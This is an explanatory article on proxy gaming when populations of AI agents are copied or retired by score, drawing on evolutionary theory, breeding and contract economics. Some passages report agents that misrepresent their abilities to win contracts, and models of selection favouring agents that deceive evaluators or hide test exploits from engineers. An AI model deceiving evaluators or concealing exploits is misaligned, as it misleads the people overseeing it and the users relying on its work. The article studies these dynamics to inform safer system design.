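# Proxy gaming in populations of AI agents that are copied or retired by score

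## How a population of AI agents is scored, copied and retired

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) with instructions, memory and tools, set up to work over many steps instead of answering a single question. Some developers run many agents at once, score each agent's work, make altered copies of the high scorers, retire the low scorers, and repeat. The population is the set of agents or agent designs running or stored at one time, from which the developer draws the next set. The idea comes from genetic algorithms, a decades-old way of searching for good designs by imitating natural selection.

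The score is a proxy for something the developer wants, such as working code or satisfied customers. Proxy gaming happens when the score rises but the outcome the developer wants does not improve.

Developers use the method mainly because tuning agents by hand is slow. *LLM-based Evolution as a Universal Optimizer*, the AI company Imbue's account of its own tool, describes how a developer often changes a prompt to fix one failure and breaks something that used to work. An automated search needs a language model that can understand and alter the candidates, and some way to score them at least approximately. Proxy gaming arises where the approximate score differs from what the developer wants.

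### One round with twenty agents

Suppose a software company has 20 agents answering support requests. All 20 run on the same language model and differ only in their written instructions. Each handles 100 requests a day.

When the day ends, an evaluator, which can be a program, a model or a person, measures three things for each agent: the percentage of requests that customers do not reopen, a clarity grade out of 100, and the day's computing bill in dollars. The grade comes from a judge model, a second language model that reads and grades the replies. The company combines the three measurements into a composite score, which here is half the percentage plus half the grade minus the bill. An agent with 80% of its requests staying closed, a grade of 70 and a $5 bill scores 40 + 35 − 5 = 70. Another with 60%, a grade of 90 and a $3 bill scores 30 + 45 − 3 = 72, so it ranks higher.

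The selection rule then determines, from the scores, which agents to copy, vary, keep or retire. The company retires the bottom five and copies each of the top five once. A language model rewrites the instructions of every copy, perhaps adding a line about apologising first or cutting a paragraph on refunds. The next day starts with 20 agents again: the top five, their five altered copies and the ten from the middle of the ranking.

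An agent's fitness is the number of copies or descendants it gets under the selection rule. Small advantages compound fast here. If one agent and all its descendants kept placing at the top, its line would grow to 2 agents after the first round, then 4, 8, 13 and 18, and it would fill the population after the sixth round, even if nobody at the company had read any replies.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran a cycle close to this one. Their 20 agents, all built on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered one arithmetic problem a round for 25 rounds. Each agent began with 1,000 units of play money and received 100 for any answer. In one version of the market, it paid a fine of 500 if the answer was wrong. In another, it paid 1 unit for every token (word fragment) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and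 left. To replace it, the researchers picked at random one of the five surviving agents with the highest average profit per round and had the model rewrite that agent's instructions "with variation". Bankruptcies averaged about two a round at most, so this selection was much gentler than the invented company's.

Many systems do without retirement and work only on the choice of parents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps its working versions in an archive, where a version's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), on agents that write machine-checkable proofs, gives a simple formula of this type:

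w = max(q, 0) / (1 + n)

Here q is the agent's quality, n is its number of children and w is its weight in the draw. An agent with a quality of 0.8 and three children gets a weight of 0.2. A weaker agent with a quality of 0.5 and no children gets a weight of 0.5, so it is more likely to be chosen as a parent. Reducing the weight of agents with more children slows takeovers like the one that filled the invented company in six rounds.

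Scoring is often the expensive step, so developers limit it. Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *The View from Nowhere*, test each new coding agent on 10 tasks and give the other 50 only to agents that reach a threshold. The rest are judged on 10 tasks alone, and some of them miss the threshold through bad luck rather than weaker ability.

### What a copy inherits

In Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market, a new agent inherits only an altered version of its parent's instructions. It starts with a fresh balance and no memory of earlier rounds. The instructions are in ordinary English, so anyone can read what the agents pass on.

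Other systems copy more. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a child receives its parent's code, including its tools and workflow. Yan and colleagues likewise let instructions, tools and workflow change while the underlying model stays fixed. A child can also inherit the choice of model. *Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Agent Systems* (Hu, Trager and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoMAS, which evolves designs for whole teams of agents. Each mutation changes one kind of component: the instructions, the tools, the language model behind a team member, or the links that determine who passes work to whom. EvoMAS also uses crossover, in which a child takes one parent's team layout and a mix of both parents' team members.

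*When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes Diagon, a simulated labour market built from 25 agents that hire one another. A child agent inherits its parent's model and skills but begins with no reputation and has to earn one. People can also do the copying. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users of AI assistants. The less successful users copy which model the more successful ones choose and what general attitude they ask it to take.

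A new agent can also draw on information from agents it isn't descended from. Imbue's tool logs past changes and their effect on the score, and shows some of these entries to the model that writes the next change. Yan and colleagues' system goes further by comparing successes, failures and earlier modifications across the population before it alters a parent, so a variant that never has a child can still influence later agents.

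None of these systems passes on changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a language model responds. Changing the weights takes training, which is a different process from selection.

### Selection, training and deliberate pursuit

Selection changes which agents exist, so a population can adapt without any individual agent changing or knowing that it is being scored. To isolate this effect, Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents the payment rule and gave them no feedback. They also withheld the rule from the model that rewrote the instructions. Asking such agents about their motives would not reveal the adaptation, because it lies in the make-up of the population.

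In training, the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts its weights in small calculated steps so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The effect can outlast any particular set of instructions because it is stored in the weights. El and Zou (2025) trained models this way to win the approval of an audience, and Pilgrim and colleagues contrast that work with their own. Hu and colleagues also distinguish this kind of training from the improvements in EvoMAS, which accumulate in stored designs and records.

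An agent that knows or guesses the score can also set out to raise it. This needs neither copying nor training and can begin in the first round. It is possible in Diagon, which shows every agent its current balance each round. Pilgrim and colleagues point to a bidding arena that Ying and colleagues built in 2026, where agents competed for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on their results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities in order to win more work.

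Real systems mix these routes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the selected parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes the next change to its code. Selection therefore acts on variants that a model designed to raise the score, rather than on random mutations. This makes it harder to identify the cause of any later gaming.

The invented company could test the routes separately. Hiding the score from the agents would stop most deliberate pursuit of it, though an agent might still guess it. Freezing the weights would rule out training. To remove selection, the company could choose by lottery which agents to copy and retire. If behaviour still drifted under the lottery, the likely cause would be a bias in the rewriting model. For example, a model asked to vary a set of instructions may tend to lengthen them, whatever the scores. Pilgrim and colleagues ran this control, with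 two random replacements a round. They note that an earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which surviving agents gave advice to new ones, could not exclude such a bias.

### What the score stands for

The target value is what the designer wants from the agents, whether or not anyone measures it. For the support company, it is that customers' problems are solved. A proxy is a measurement the designer uses in place of the target value. Requests that stay closed are a reasonable proxy, since most customers who stop writing have what they needed, though some have given up.

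Proxy gaming is a rise in the proxy without a matching rise in the target value. Suppose one altered copy answers so tediously that customers stop replying. Its share of closed requests rises, the company copies it, and the habit spreads. Pilgrim and colleagues use a related term, reward hacking, for agents that obtain a reward without doing the task it was meant to encourage, and they hesitate to apply it to a population whose agents never knew the payment rule. Proxy gaming, as used here, requires no intention, so it covers both such a population and a scheming agent.

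The general principle is Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", as quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019). The popular version is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four variants. In the regressional variant, the proxy is noisy, so selecting the highest scores also selects errors that happened to raise the score. In the extremal variant, hard selection pushes the population into a range where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal because the proxy doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example that longer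 answers tend to be better only because informative answers tend to be long. In the adversarial variant, an agent whose goals differ from the designer's deliberately manipulates the proxy.

Only deliberate gaming needs an agent that pursues the score. The other variants can arise under selection alone, and noise is present wherever measurement is imperfect. How much harm it does depends on the shape of the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure M as the goal G plus an error ξ:

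M = G + ξ

If the error follows a normal distribution, the effect is very weak, and choosing by the score M remains a fair way to choose by the goal G. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large errors, though rare, are far more common than very large values of G, and the correlation between M and G turns negative among the top values of M. A scoring bug worth hundreds of points is roughly this sort of error, and a developer who copies only the highest scorers in a large population is choosing from the range where such errors are concentrated.

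### Selection rules in use

Designers get scores from different sources. A fixed benchmark gives every agent the same tasks, usually with an automatic check such as software tests. Where no answer key exists, a judge model can grade the work, and some designers make part of the decision depend on other agents or on money. The table also includes three systems not mentioned above. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) evolves teams of agents for both ability and safety. AgentBazaar is a platform of 104 agents, and its operator, Sunjun, explains its rules in *My 104 AI Agents Started Producing Bullshit*. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) documents Spore.fun, an experiment with self-funding agents on cryptocurrency markets.

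| Source of the score | System | Which agents gain descendants or influence, and which leave |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang and colleagues) | Higher scores and fewer existing children raise the chance of becoming a parent; only versions that fail to run or can no longer edit code leave |
| Benchmarks, with ability and safety kept as separate scores | AgentBreeder (Rosser and Foerster) | Within each group of similar designs, parents are those that no rival beats on one score without losing on the other; no design leaves |
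| Judge model | EvoMAS (Hu and colleagues) | The design with the highest grade, minus a charge for running costs, joins the pool after each task; no design leaves the pool |
| Judge model and votes of other agents | AgentBazaar (Sunjun) | Grades of 0 to 2 feed a reputation; agents with a high reputation teach their methods to others, and agents can vote to exile underperformers |
| Earnings | Arithmetic market (Pilgrim and colleagues) | Bankrupt agents leave; altered copies of the five most profitable replace them |
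| Earnings | Diagon (Liu and colleagues) | Every six rounds the poorest agent leaves and the wealthiest has a child |
| Earnings | Spore.fun (Hu and Rong) | An agent reproduces when the market values its token at $500,000, and self-destructs if it misses that mark within a set period, for example 14 days |

Outright deletion is less common than the word "evolution" suggests. The first three systems in the table keep their working designs, and a low score only makes a design less likely to be chosen as a parent. If a design has learned to game its score, correcting the evaluator lowers the design's rank in later rounds, but it stays in storage as a possible parent until someone removes it.

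## How selection changes traits that nobody scores

When a company copies a high-scoring agent, the copy inherits all of the agent's instructions, including those that didn't raise the score. Any trait that the high scorers share becomes more common, whether or not the company measures it. If the agents that close the most requests happen to be careless, carelessness spreads. A population can move away from the target value this way even if no agent is trying to game the score.

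### The Price equation

George Price, an American who took up evolutionary theory in London, published an equation around 1970 that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. He meant it to apply "not only to genetical selection but to selection in general", a line quoted by Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. Written with relative fitness, the equation is:

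Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E[(w/w̄) × Δz]

Here z is any numerical trait, such as the percentage of questions an agent answers correctly. The population average of z is z̄, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round to the next. An agent's fitness, w, is the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness. The ratio w/w̄ is relative fitness, so an agent with a ratio of 2 leaves twice as many copies as the average agent. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. On the right-hand side, Δz is the difference between an agent's trait and the average among its own copies, and E means the average over all the parents.

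The covariance term measures selection. The other term, usually called the transmission term, collects everything that happens to the trait during copying.

In one example, four agents leave 8, 6, 4 and 2 copies and answer 60, 70, 80 and 90% of questions correctly. The least accurate agent leaves the most copies, perhaps because it is the fastest. The agents average 5 copies and 75% accuracy. For each agent, we multiply its difference from the average number of copies by its difference from the average accuracy. The covariance is the average of these four products.

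| Agent | Copies left (w) | Relative fitness (w/w̄) | Accuracy (z) | Product of the distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1.6 | 60 | 0.6 × −15 = −9 |
| B | 6 | 1.2 | 70 | 0.2 × −5 = −1 |
| C | 4 | 0.8 | 80 | −0.2 × 5 = −1 |
| D | 2 | 0.4 | 90 | −0.6 × 15 = −9 |

The products add up to −20, and dividing by four gives a covariance of −5. Counting the copies gives the same answer. If 20 exact copies replace their parents, eight have an accuracy of 60%, six have 70%, four have 80% and two have 90%, which averages 70%. Mean accuracy has fallen by five points in one round, even though every copy is as accurate as its parent.

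Exact copying makes the transmission term zero. Suppose the model that rewrites the instructions improves agent A's copies by five points and leaves the others unchanged. Agent A's copies make up eight of the 20, so the term adds 8/20 × 5 = 2 points and the new average is 72%. The term includes relative fitness because the same improvement to agent D's two copies would add only half a point.

If exact copies keep leaving as many descendants as their parents did, average accuracy falls to 66.7% in the second round and 64.6% in the third. The decline slows because fewer accurate agents remain. Average accuracy cannot fall below 60% unless the rewriting produces a variant less accurate than agent A.

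Some theorists think the equation is empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues call it a mathematical tautology and compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that the secret of success is to score one more goal than the opponent. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield quote that charge with approval. Frank agrees that the equation is an identity, and had used the word "tautology" himself, but he argues that rewriting a quantity in another form can reveal new relations. He also accepts that the equation alone doesn't contain enough information to follow a population over many rounds. For instance, the forecast for the second and third rounds above needed an extra assumption about future fitness.

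A developer who logs which agent descends from which can calculate both terms of the identity for any trait they measure. They can then see whether a fall in accuracy came from the choice of parents or from the rewriting, though the identity can't explain why inaccurate agents left more copies.

### How far an unscored trait moves

A designer often knows the selection rule, such as "keep the top quarter", and wants to predict its side effects before applying it. Animal breeders face the same problem and have formulas for it.

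Selection intensity measures the strength of a selection rule. Groen Kennisnet's *9.5 Selected proportion and selection intensity*, from a Dutch online textbook on breeding, defines it as the selected group's average, expressed in standard deviations (a measure of how widely a population spreads around its mean). If scores follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, the intensity is the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the proportion kept, according to *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response*. For the top 25%, the cut-off lies 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, where the curve's height is 0.318. Dividing by 0.25 gives 1.27. The parents therefore average 1.27 standard deviations above the population mean, and if copying is faithful, the next round will average that far above the old mean too.

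Any other trait moves by that amount multiplied by its correlation with the score. Breeders call this the correlated response:

R = i × r

R is the shift in the unscored trait, measured in that trait's standard deviations, i is the selection intensity, and r is the trait's correlation with the score, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across the agents and a correlation of −0.3 with the score. Keeping the top quarter shifts average accuracy by 1.27 × −0.3 = −0.38 standard deviations, a loss of 3.8 points in one round. The loss would be 5.3 points if only the top 10% were kept and 8 points if only the top 1% were, based on the intensities of 1.755 and 2.665 in the table in Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix*.

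These figures assume a large population and a linear relation between the traits. For the top five of only 20 agents, the average lead is about 1.21 standard deviations. The figures also hold for only one round at a time, because selection changes the correlations among the remaining agents.

Dairy breeding shows a neglected trait declining over decades. According to *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*, breeders selected cows exclusively for milk production and expected better management to make up for any loss of fertility. It didn't, and fertility declined markedly. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* examined genetic changes from 40 years of this selection, starting in 1964. Of the 234 genome regions that selection had affected, 125 contained or were near genes with known roles in fertility. This is suggestive, but a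 region near a fertility gene didn't necessarily cause the decline.

*Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows* describes a debate over whether fertility declined because it was negatively correlated with milk production or simply because nobody selected for it. The correlations in that study's cows were small and could have been zero, but some earlier studies had found unfavourable ones.

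A designer of agents would want to know which explanation applies. If speed and accuracy trade off in the underlying model, adding accuracy to the score will make agents somewhat slower. But if accuracy erodes because each rewrite damages it slightly and nobody removes the damaged copies, a minimum standard for accuracy might stop the loss without slowing agents much.

A trait uncorrelated with the score should change little. *Effects of selection for fast growth on survival rate during grow-out phase* reports such a case in farmed prawns. The genetic correlation between weight and survival was −0.10 (standard error 0.09). Over generations of selection for growth, the estimated effect on survival was at most 0.13% of the mean.

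### High scores that were luck

A score based on few tasks reflects luck as well as ability. Suppose all 20 support agents would resolve 70% of requests in the long run, and the company scores each of them on 10 requests. The top five will average about 87% by chance, but their copies will average 70% on new requests. If the company scored each agent on 100 requests, the top five would average only about 76%.

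When agents differ in ability, the company selects for some ability as well as luck. Breeders account for this by multiplying the selection intensity by the correlation between measured and true merit, as *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* does. Suppose true ability has a standard deviation of 10 points around the same 70% average. Scoring on 10 requests adds noise of about 14 points, which makes the correlation 0.57. If the company keeps the top quarter of a large population, a selection intensity of 1.27, the parents' scores lead the average by 22 points, but their copies lead by only 1.27 × 0.57 × 10, or about 7 points. With 100 requests, the correlation rises to 0.91, and the parents lead by 14 points and their copies by more than 11.

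If z in the Price equation is the score itself, this drop appears in the transmission term, because copies score below their parents even when their instructions are identical. A designer could easily mistake it for damage done by the rewriting model. Retesting the parents alongside their copies would separate the two explanations, since parents that scored high by luck would also score lower the second time.

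Noise also weakens the score's correlation with every unscored trait, so it slows harmful side effects along with useful progress. But it adds random changes. When the company copies a lucky agent's instructions, it copies the agent's habits too, and in a small population an arbitrary habit can become common. Copying can quickly eliminate most lineages even when scores play no part. In the runs where Pilgrim and colleagues chose parents and removals by lottery, an average of only 6.7 of the 20 founding agents still had descendants after 25 rounds.

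### A market that charged for words

Pilgrim and colleagues designed their simulated market to produce a correlated response. Language models tend to do better at arithmetic when they write out their working, which uses tokens. The researchers chose this known link between accuracy and token use so that a price on one would change the other.

Each problem asked the agents to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. The researchers switched off the model's extended thinking mode. They paid 100 units for every answer, then deducted 500 for a wrong answer in the accuracy market, or 1 per token in the token market. The lottery runs had no money. The researchers ran each version ten times, using the same sets of problems, and collected 1,751 sets of instructions.

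Agents in the two markets initially lost units at about the same rate. The average agent in the accuracy market got 37% of its answers right and lost 215 units a round. The average agent in the token market wrote 309 tokens and lost 209 units a round. At either rate, a starting balance of 1,000 units runs out in the fifth round.

| Version | Correct answers, round 1 to round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 |
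|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Lottery | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the token market, token use fell by nearly half and correct answers by almost three-quarters. No agent aimed for this, since none knew the payment rule or its own results. Later agents in the token market had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy market had "Double-check your calculations".

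In the lottery runs, rewriting without selection appeared to make agents wordier and more accurate, although neither change was statistically significant over ten runs. If the tendency is real, the transmission term was positive in the token market, and selection outweighed it. The researchers compared the final rounds of the markets with those of the lottery and attributed both falls in the token market and the rise in accuracy in the accuracy market to selection. They could not attribute the accuracy market's higher token use to selection, because the lottery's agents had become wordier too.

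Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. The correlation was almost as strong in the lottery runs, at 0.78, so it comes from the underlying model and existed before any market selection.

Selection was also more severe in the token market. In eight of its ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. The leading line held 93% of the final population on average, compared with 47% in the accuracy market. A likely reason is that agents in the accuracy market became profitable. At 94% accuracy, the average agent gained 70 units a round, and bankruptcies became rare. The average agent in the token market still lost 60 units a round at 160 tokens, so agents kept going bankrupt and being replaced by terser ones.

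The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the researchers adjusted the population size and other settings in a pilot. It shows that selection alone can make a population less accurate, but the researchers chose a trait they already knew was strongly linked to the score. It does not show how common or how strong such links are in real populations. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that agents with poor results seem less likely to succeed where customers check the work. They expect the danger to lie in areas where nobody can check the work or nobody does. They suggest a follow-up experiment that penalizes both token use and wrong answers.

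### Whether "gaming" is the right word

Losses in the token market shrank from 209 units a round to 60 while correct answers nearly disappeared, which looks like gaming. Pilgrim and colleagues hesitate to call it reward hacking because, they write, the drop in accuracy came from a collective selection process, "not from an individual agent exploiting a specification".

They are right about the cause. The word "gaming" suggests that an agent is exploiting the score on purpose, and someone who believes this will try to stop it, for example by adding an instruction to be honest. That would have changed nothing here, because an agent told to answer without showing its working was obeying its instructions.

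Profit in the token market was a proxy for correct answers, and it improved while the target value fell. The agents' starting instructions described an arithmetic-answering service, which exists to give correct answers, but the market paid for submitted answers as a stand-in for correct ones. It also charged for words, so it ended up with cheap answers. One could argue that the designer simply chose a bad objective and nothing was gamed, but that view leaves out the purpose of the service.

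*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models the same issue in scientific research. It simulates 100 laboratories that never cheat. More effort reduces a lab's false positives but slows its work, and only positive findings are publishable. In every time step, the oldest of ten randomly drawn labs closes, and the lab with the most rewards among another ten founds a successor with slightly altered methods. Effort declines steadily, and false discoveries increase.

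The model's formulas imply strong selection for low effort. When a lab detects 80% of true effects and one hypothesis in ten is true, a lab at the starting effort of 75 publishes a new finding in about 8% of time steps, and 36% of its findings are false. At the minimum effort of 1, a lab publishes in 68% of time steps, and 88% of its findings are false. The low-effort lab publishes almost nine times as much, and its successors inherit its low effort without anyone deciding to be careless.

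In one version of Smaldino and McElreath's model, half of all studies repeated earlier ones, and a failed replication penalised the original lab by 100 times the value of a finding. Effort fell more slowly but still fell to its minimum. Unless other labs repeat every study several times, some careless labs escape detection and outperform the careful ones. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* reduces the argument to two conditions: successful researchers pass on their methods, and high output goes with reduced rigour. Rigour is the unscored trait here, and it declines as a correlated response to selection for output.

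The result in both cases can reasonably be called "gaming", since the score improved while what it was meant to measure got worse. But the word is misleading as a description of the process, because it draws attention to the honesty of individuals when the selection rule is what needs to change.

### Agents that design their own successors

In the examples so far, a copy closely resembled its parent. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers AI systems that design their own successors, which may have little in common with them. The work is purely mathematical.

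Harris starts from Fisher's fundamental theorem, a result in biology. If copies are exact, average fitness never falls, and each round it rises by the variance of fitness divided by its mean. In the Price equation example, the four agents' fitness has a variance of 5 and a mean of 5, so average fitness rises by 1, from 5 to 6, in the same round that accuracy drops by five points. If copies differ from their parents, the theorem no longer guarantees even the rise in fitness.

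In Harris's model, every possible program is a point on an endlessly branching tree. Branches run from each program to the successors it might design, with probabilities that depend on that program. No branch leads back to an earlier program. Humans control only fitness, defined as the computing resources they allocate to a program's descendants.

Average fitness can fall forever in a tree of programs that design their successors. In the simplest case, every program designs just one successor, which is slightly less fit. There are no alternatives to select, so fitness falls with each generation.

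Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's line grows per generation:

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s), as s grows without limit

A program's line consists of the program and its descendants. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After ten generations, A's line has a size of 3 and B's has a size of 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58. B's line then makes up 95% of the two lines combined, although A started with twice B's fitness. The long-run growth factor per generation is 1 for A's line and 1.5 for B's. A descendant's line can never have a higher long-run growth factor than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes it. Any line whose long-run growth factor is below that of the whole population shrinks towards a zero share.

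Selection in this model therefore spreads the ability to design successors that people will fund. A program could have that ability and still be mediocre at its current task.

To guarantee that fitness rises, Harris adds a condition called η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only further locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average converges to the highest value that any program on the tree can reach or approach. Locked copies keep each good design from being lost, and the fittest locked lines outgrow the rest. Harris also considers a weaker condition, under which every program has at least a probability η of producing a successor as fit as itself. This guarantees only that the long-run geometric average of fitness stays at or above η times the maximum, and the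 ordinary average can keep rising and falling.

Archives of agents serve a purpose similar to locking. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps all its working versions, so one poor generation can't wipe out a good design. But Harris's theorem doesn't apply to it directly, because its stored versions, unlike locked copies, keep producing altered children.

High fitness benefits people only if it comes with high utility, Harris's term for a program's actual value to humans. He proves that if average utility is a bounded and continuous function of fitness, the population's expected utility converges to the average utility at maximum fitness, which may not be the highest utility available. If the programs that attract the most resources are exploiting the funding decision, expected utility converges to the average utility of those programs, even if it is low.

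When utility has no lower bound, expected utility may not converge to that level. Most programs can have close to the maximum fitness while a shrinking share stays far below it, and those few can do enough harm to outweigh the rest. If the share of bad programs halved every generation while the damage each did quadrupled, expected damage would double each time. In Harris's example, utility is the logarithm of fitness, so a single program with zero fitness contributes minus infinity. Someone who saw only a rising average score could not detect either case.

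Harris then models deception. He assumes that fitness is the sum of a part that comes from real capability and a part that comes from deceiving the people who evaluate the programs:

f = f_C + f_D

Suppose capability can add up to 10 to a program's fitness and deception up to 4. Under locking, average fitness converges to the maximum of 14, which requires both capability and deception to be at their maximum. High capability doesn't protect against deception, because a capable program that deceives always has more descendants than an equally capable one that doesn't.

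Harris's conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that the contributions to fitness simply add up. If evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough and cut their resources, deception would lower fitness and selection would remove it. The second is that any level of capability can occur with any level of deception, and that a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. If deception took effort that capability needed, programs might be unable to maximise both, and the population would settle on some compromise. Harris also leaves out communication between systems, strategic responses to people's behaviour, and the merging of designs, though existing systems already do some of these things. EvoMAS, for example, combines parts of two parents.

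### Objective criteria as a remedy

Harris tentatively concludes that developers may reduce selection for deceiving human evaluators by basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. He acknowledges that such criteria would still allow reward hacking.

The simulated markets fit both halves of that claim. Every payment was automatic, so a persuasive answer earned no more than a blunt one, and Pilgrim and colleagues report no deception. In the accuracy market, payment depended on giving the right answer, which was the actual goal, and accuracy rose to 94%. The token market used an equally objective measure, but accuracy fell to 10%. A token count is exact, but it doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. The number of publications in Smaldino and McElreath's model is just as objective.

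Objective tests of the right quantity can also fail, because agents can find ways to pass them without doing the task. Deception may then become useful again. Suppose a company selects only on automatic tests, but its engineers read the logs and remove any agent they catch exploiting a test. Agents that hide their exploits from the engineers survive longer and leave more copies, because human judgement is again part of the selection rule.

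Many tasks also lack an objective test of what the designer wants. The invented support company could stop agents from gaining by writing replies that appeal to its judge model if it dropped the judge and relied only on closed requests and computing bills, which it can count. But closed requests would then carry more weight, and the agent whose tedious replies make customers give up does well on that measure.

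## How the make-up of a composite score decides what is neglected

Most composite scores, like the support company's, are weighted sums, in which the designer multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results. An agent rises in the ranking by adding points to the total. Some kinds of work add points much faster than others, so an agent's priorities can differ from those the weights seem to set.

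### What an hour of work earns

The return on any kind of work is:

score gained per hour = sum of (weight × yield)

Yield is the number of points an hour of work adds to a measurement. Suppose a company scores its coding agents with weights of 0.5 on tests passed, 0.3 on output volume and 0.2 on a judge model's rating.

| An hour of | Test points | Volume points | Rating points | Score gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
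| Hard fixes | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 |
| Report writing | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.0 |
| Security work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tests have the largest weight, but reports are quick to produce, so an hour of writing them adds twice as many points as an hour of hard fixes. A judge model that rewards polished style would widen the difference. Over an eight-hour day, an agent that only fixes bugs gains 16 points and one that only writes reports gains 32. A report writer that spends two of those hours on security gains 8 fewer points. The company will therefore copy agents whose instructions happen to favour reports.

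The company could put more weight on tests. If volume and rating keep their 3:2 ratio, hard fixes earn more than reports once tests have over two-thirds of the total weight. This advantage may not last, because the remaining bugs get harder and an hour of fixing yields less, while reports stay easy to write.

Security is a neglected trait here, and no set of weights can change that. Better security doesn't raise any of the measurements, so the company has to start measuring security before it can reward it.

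### Paying for part of a job

Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer has noisy measurements of some of them and pays a wage that rises linearly with those measurements. If the worker cares only about total effort, not how it is divided, they will spend their time wherever the bonus is highest. A task the employer can't measure earns no bonus, so the worker will spend time on it only if the measured tasks earn no bonus either.

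Their example is a builder renovating a house. If the job is worthless without courtesy and attention to detail, which the owner can't measure, the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even though the owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time.

Tasks often compete less completely than this. In a more general version with one measured and one unmeasured task, the best bonus for the measured task has the same sign as:

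B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of slightly more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The fraction, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose an extra hour of bug fixing is worth 10, an extra hour of security work is worth 30, and each hour of bug fixing displaces half an hour of security work. Then 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −5, so the best bonus for fixing bugs is negative, even though fixing bugs is useful. If work on one task makes the other easier, the fraction is negative and a larger bonus is justified.

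The fixed-wage result assumes that people do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer prefers. Language-model agents arguably fit this assumption, since they follow instructions without pay. In a population of agents, choosing which ones to copy by lottery is the closest equivalent to a fixed wage. It removes the pressure to neglect security, along with the pressure to improve at anything.

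Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the other tasks to a second worker with weaker ones. The coding company could select its bug fixers by test results and keep security reviewers in a separate group with fixed instructions. Security work would no longer compete with report writing, but the company would still have no way to select better reviewers.

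### Attributes missing from the score

Designers often have good reasons to leave something out of a score. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions with contracts, which omit some actions because nobody can observe them or because checking them would cost too much. It recommends that designers accept that some omissions will remain and plan for them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a machine that keeps optimising an incomplete score. A person values several attributes of the world, but the score includes only some of them, and all the attributes compete for limited resources. If the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a scored attribute. That would increase the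 score, so the state could not be final.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The score counts only revenue and engagement. These illustrative numbers fit the constraint, with zero as the minimum for each attribute:

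| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout. Total value also rises at first, because the system starts with very little revenue and engagement, but ends below its starting level.

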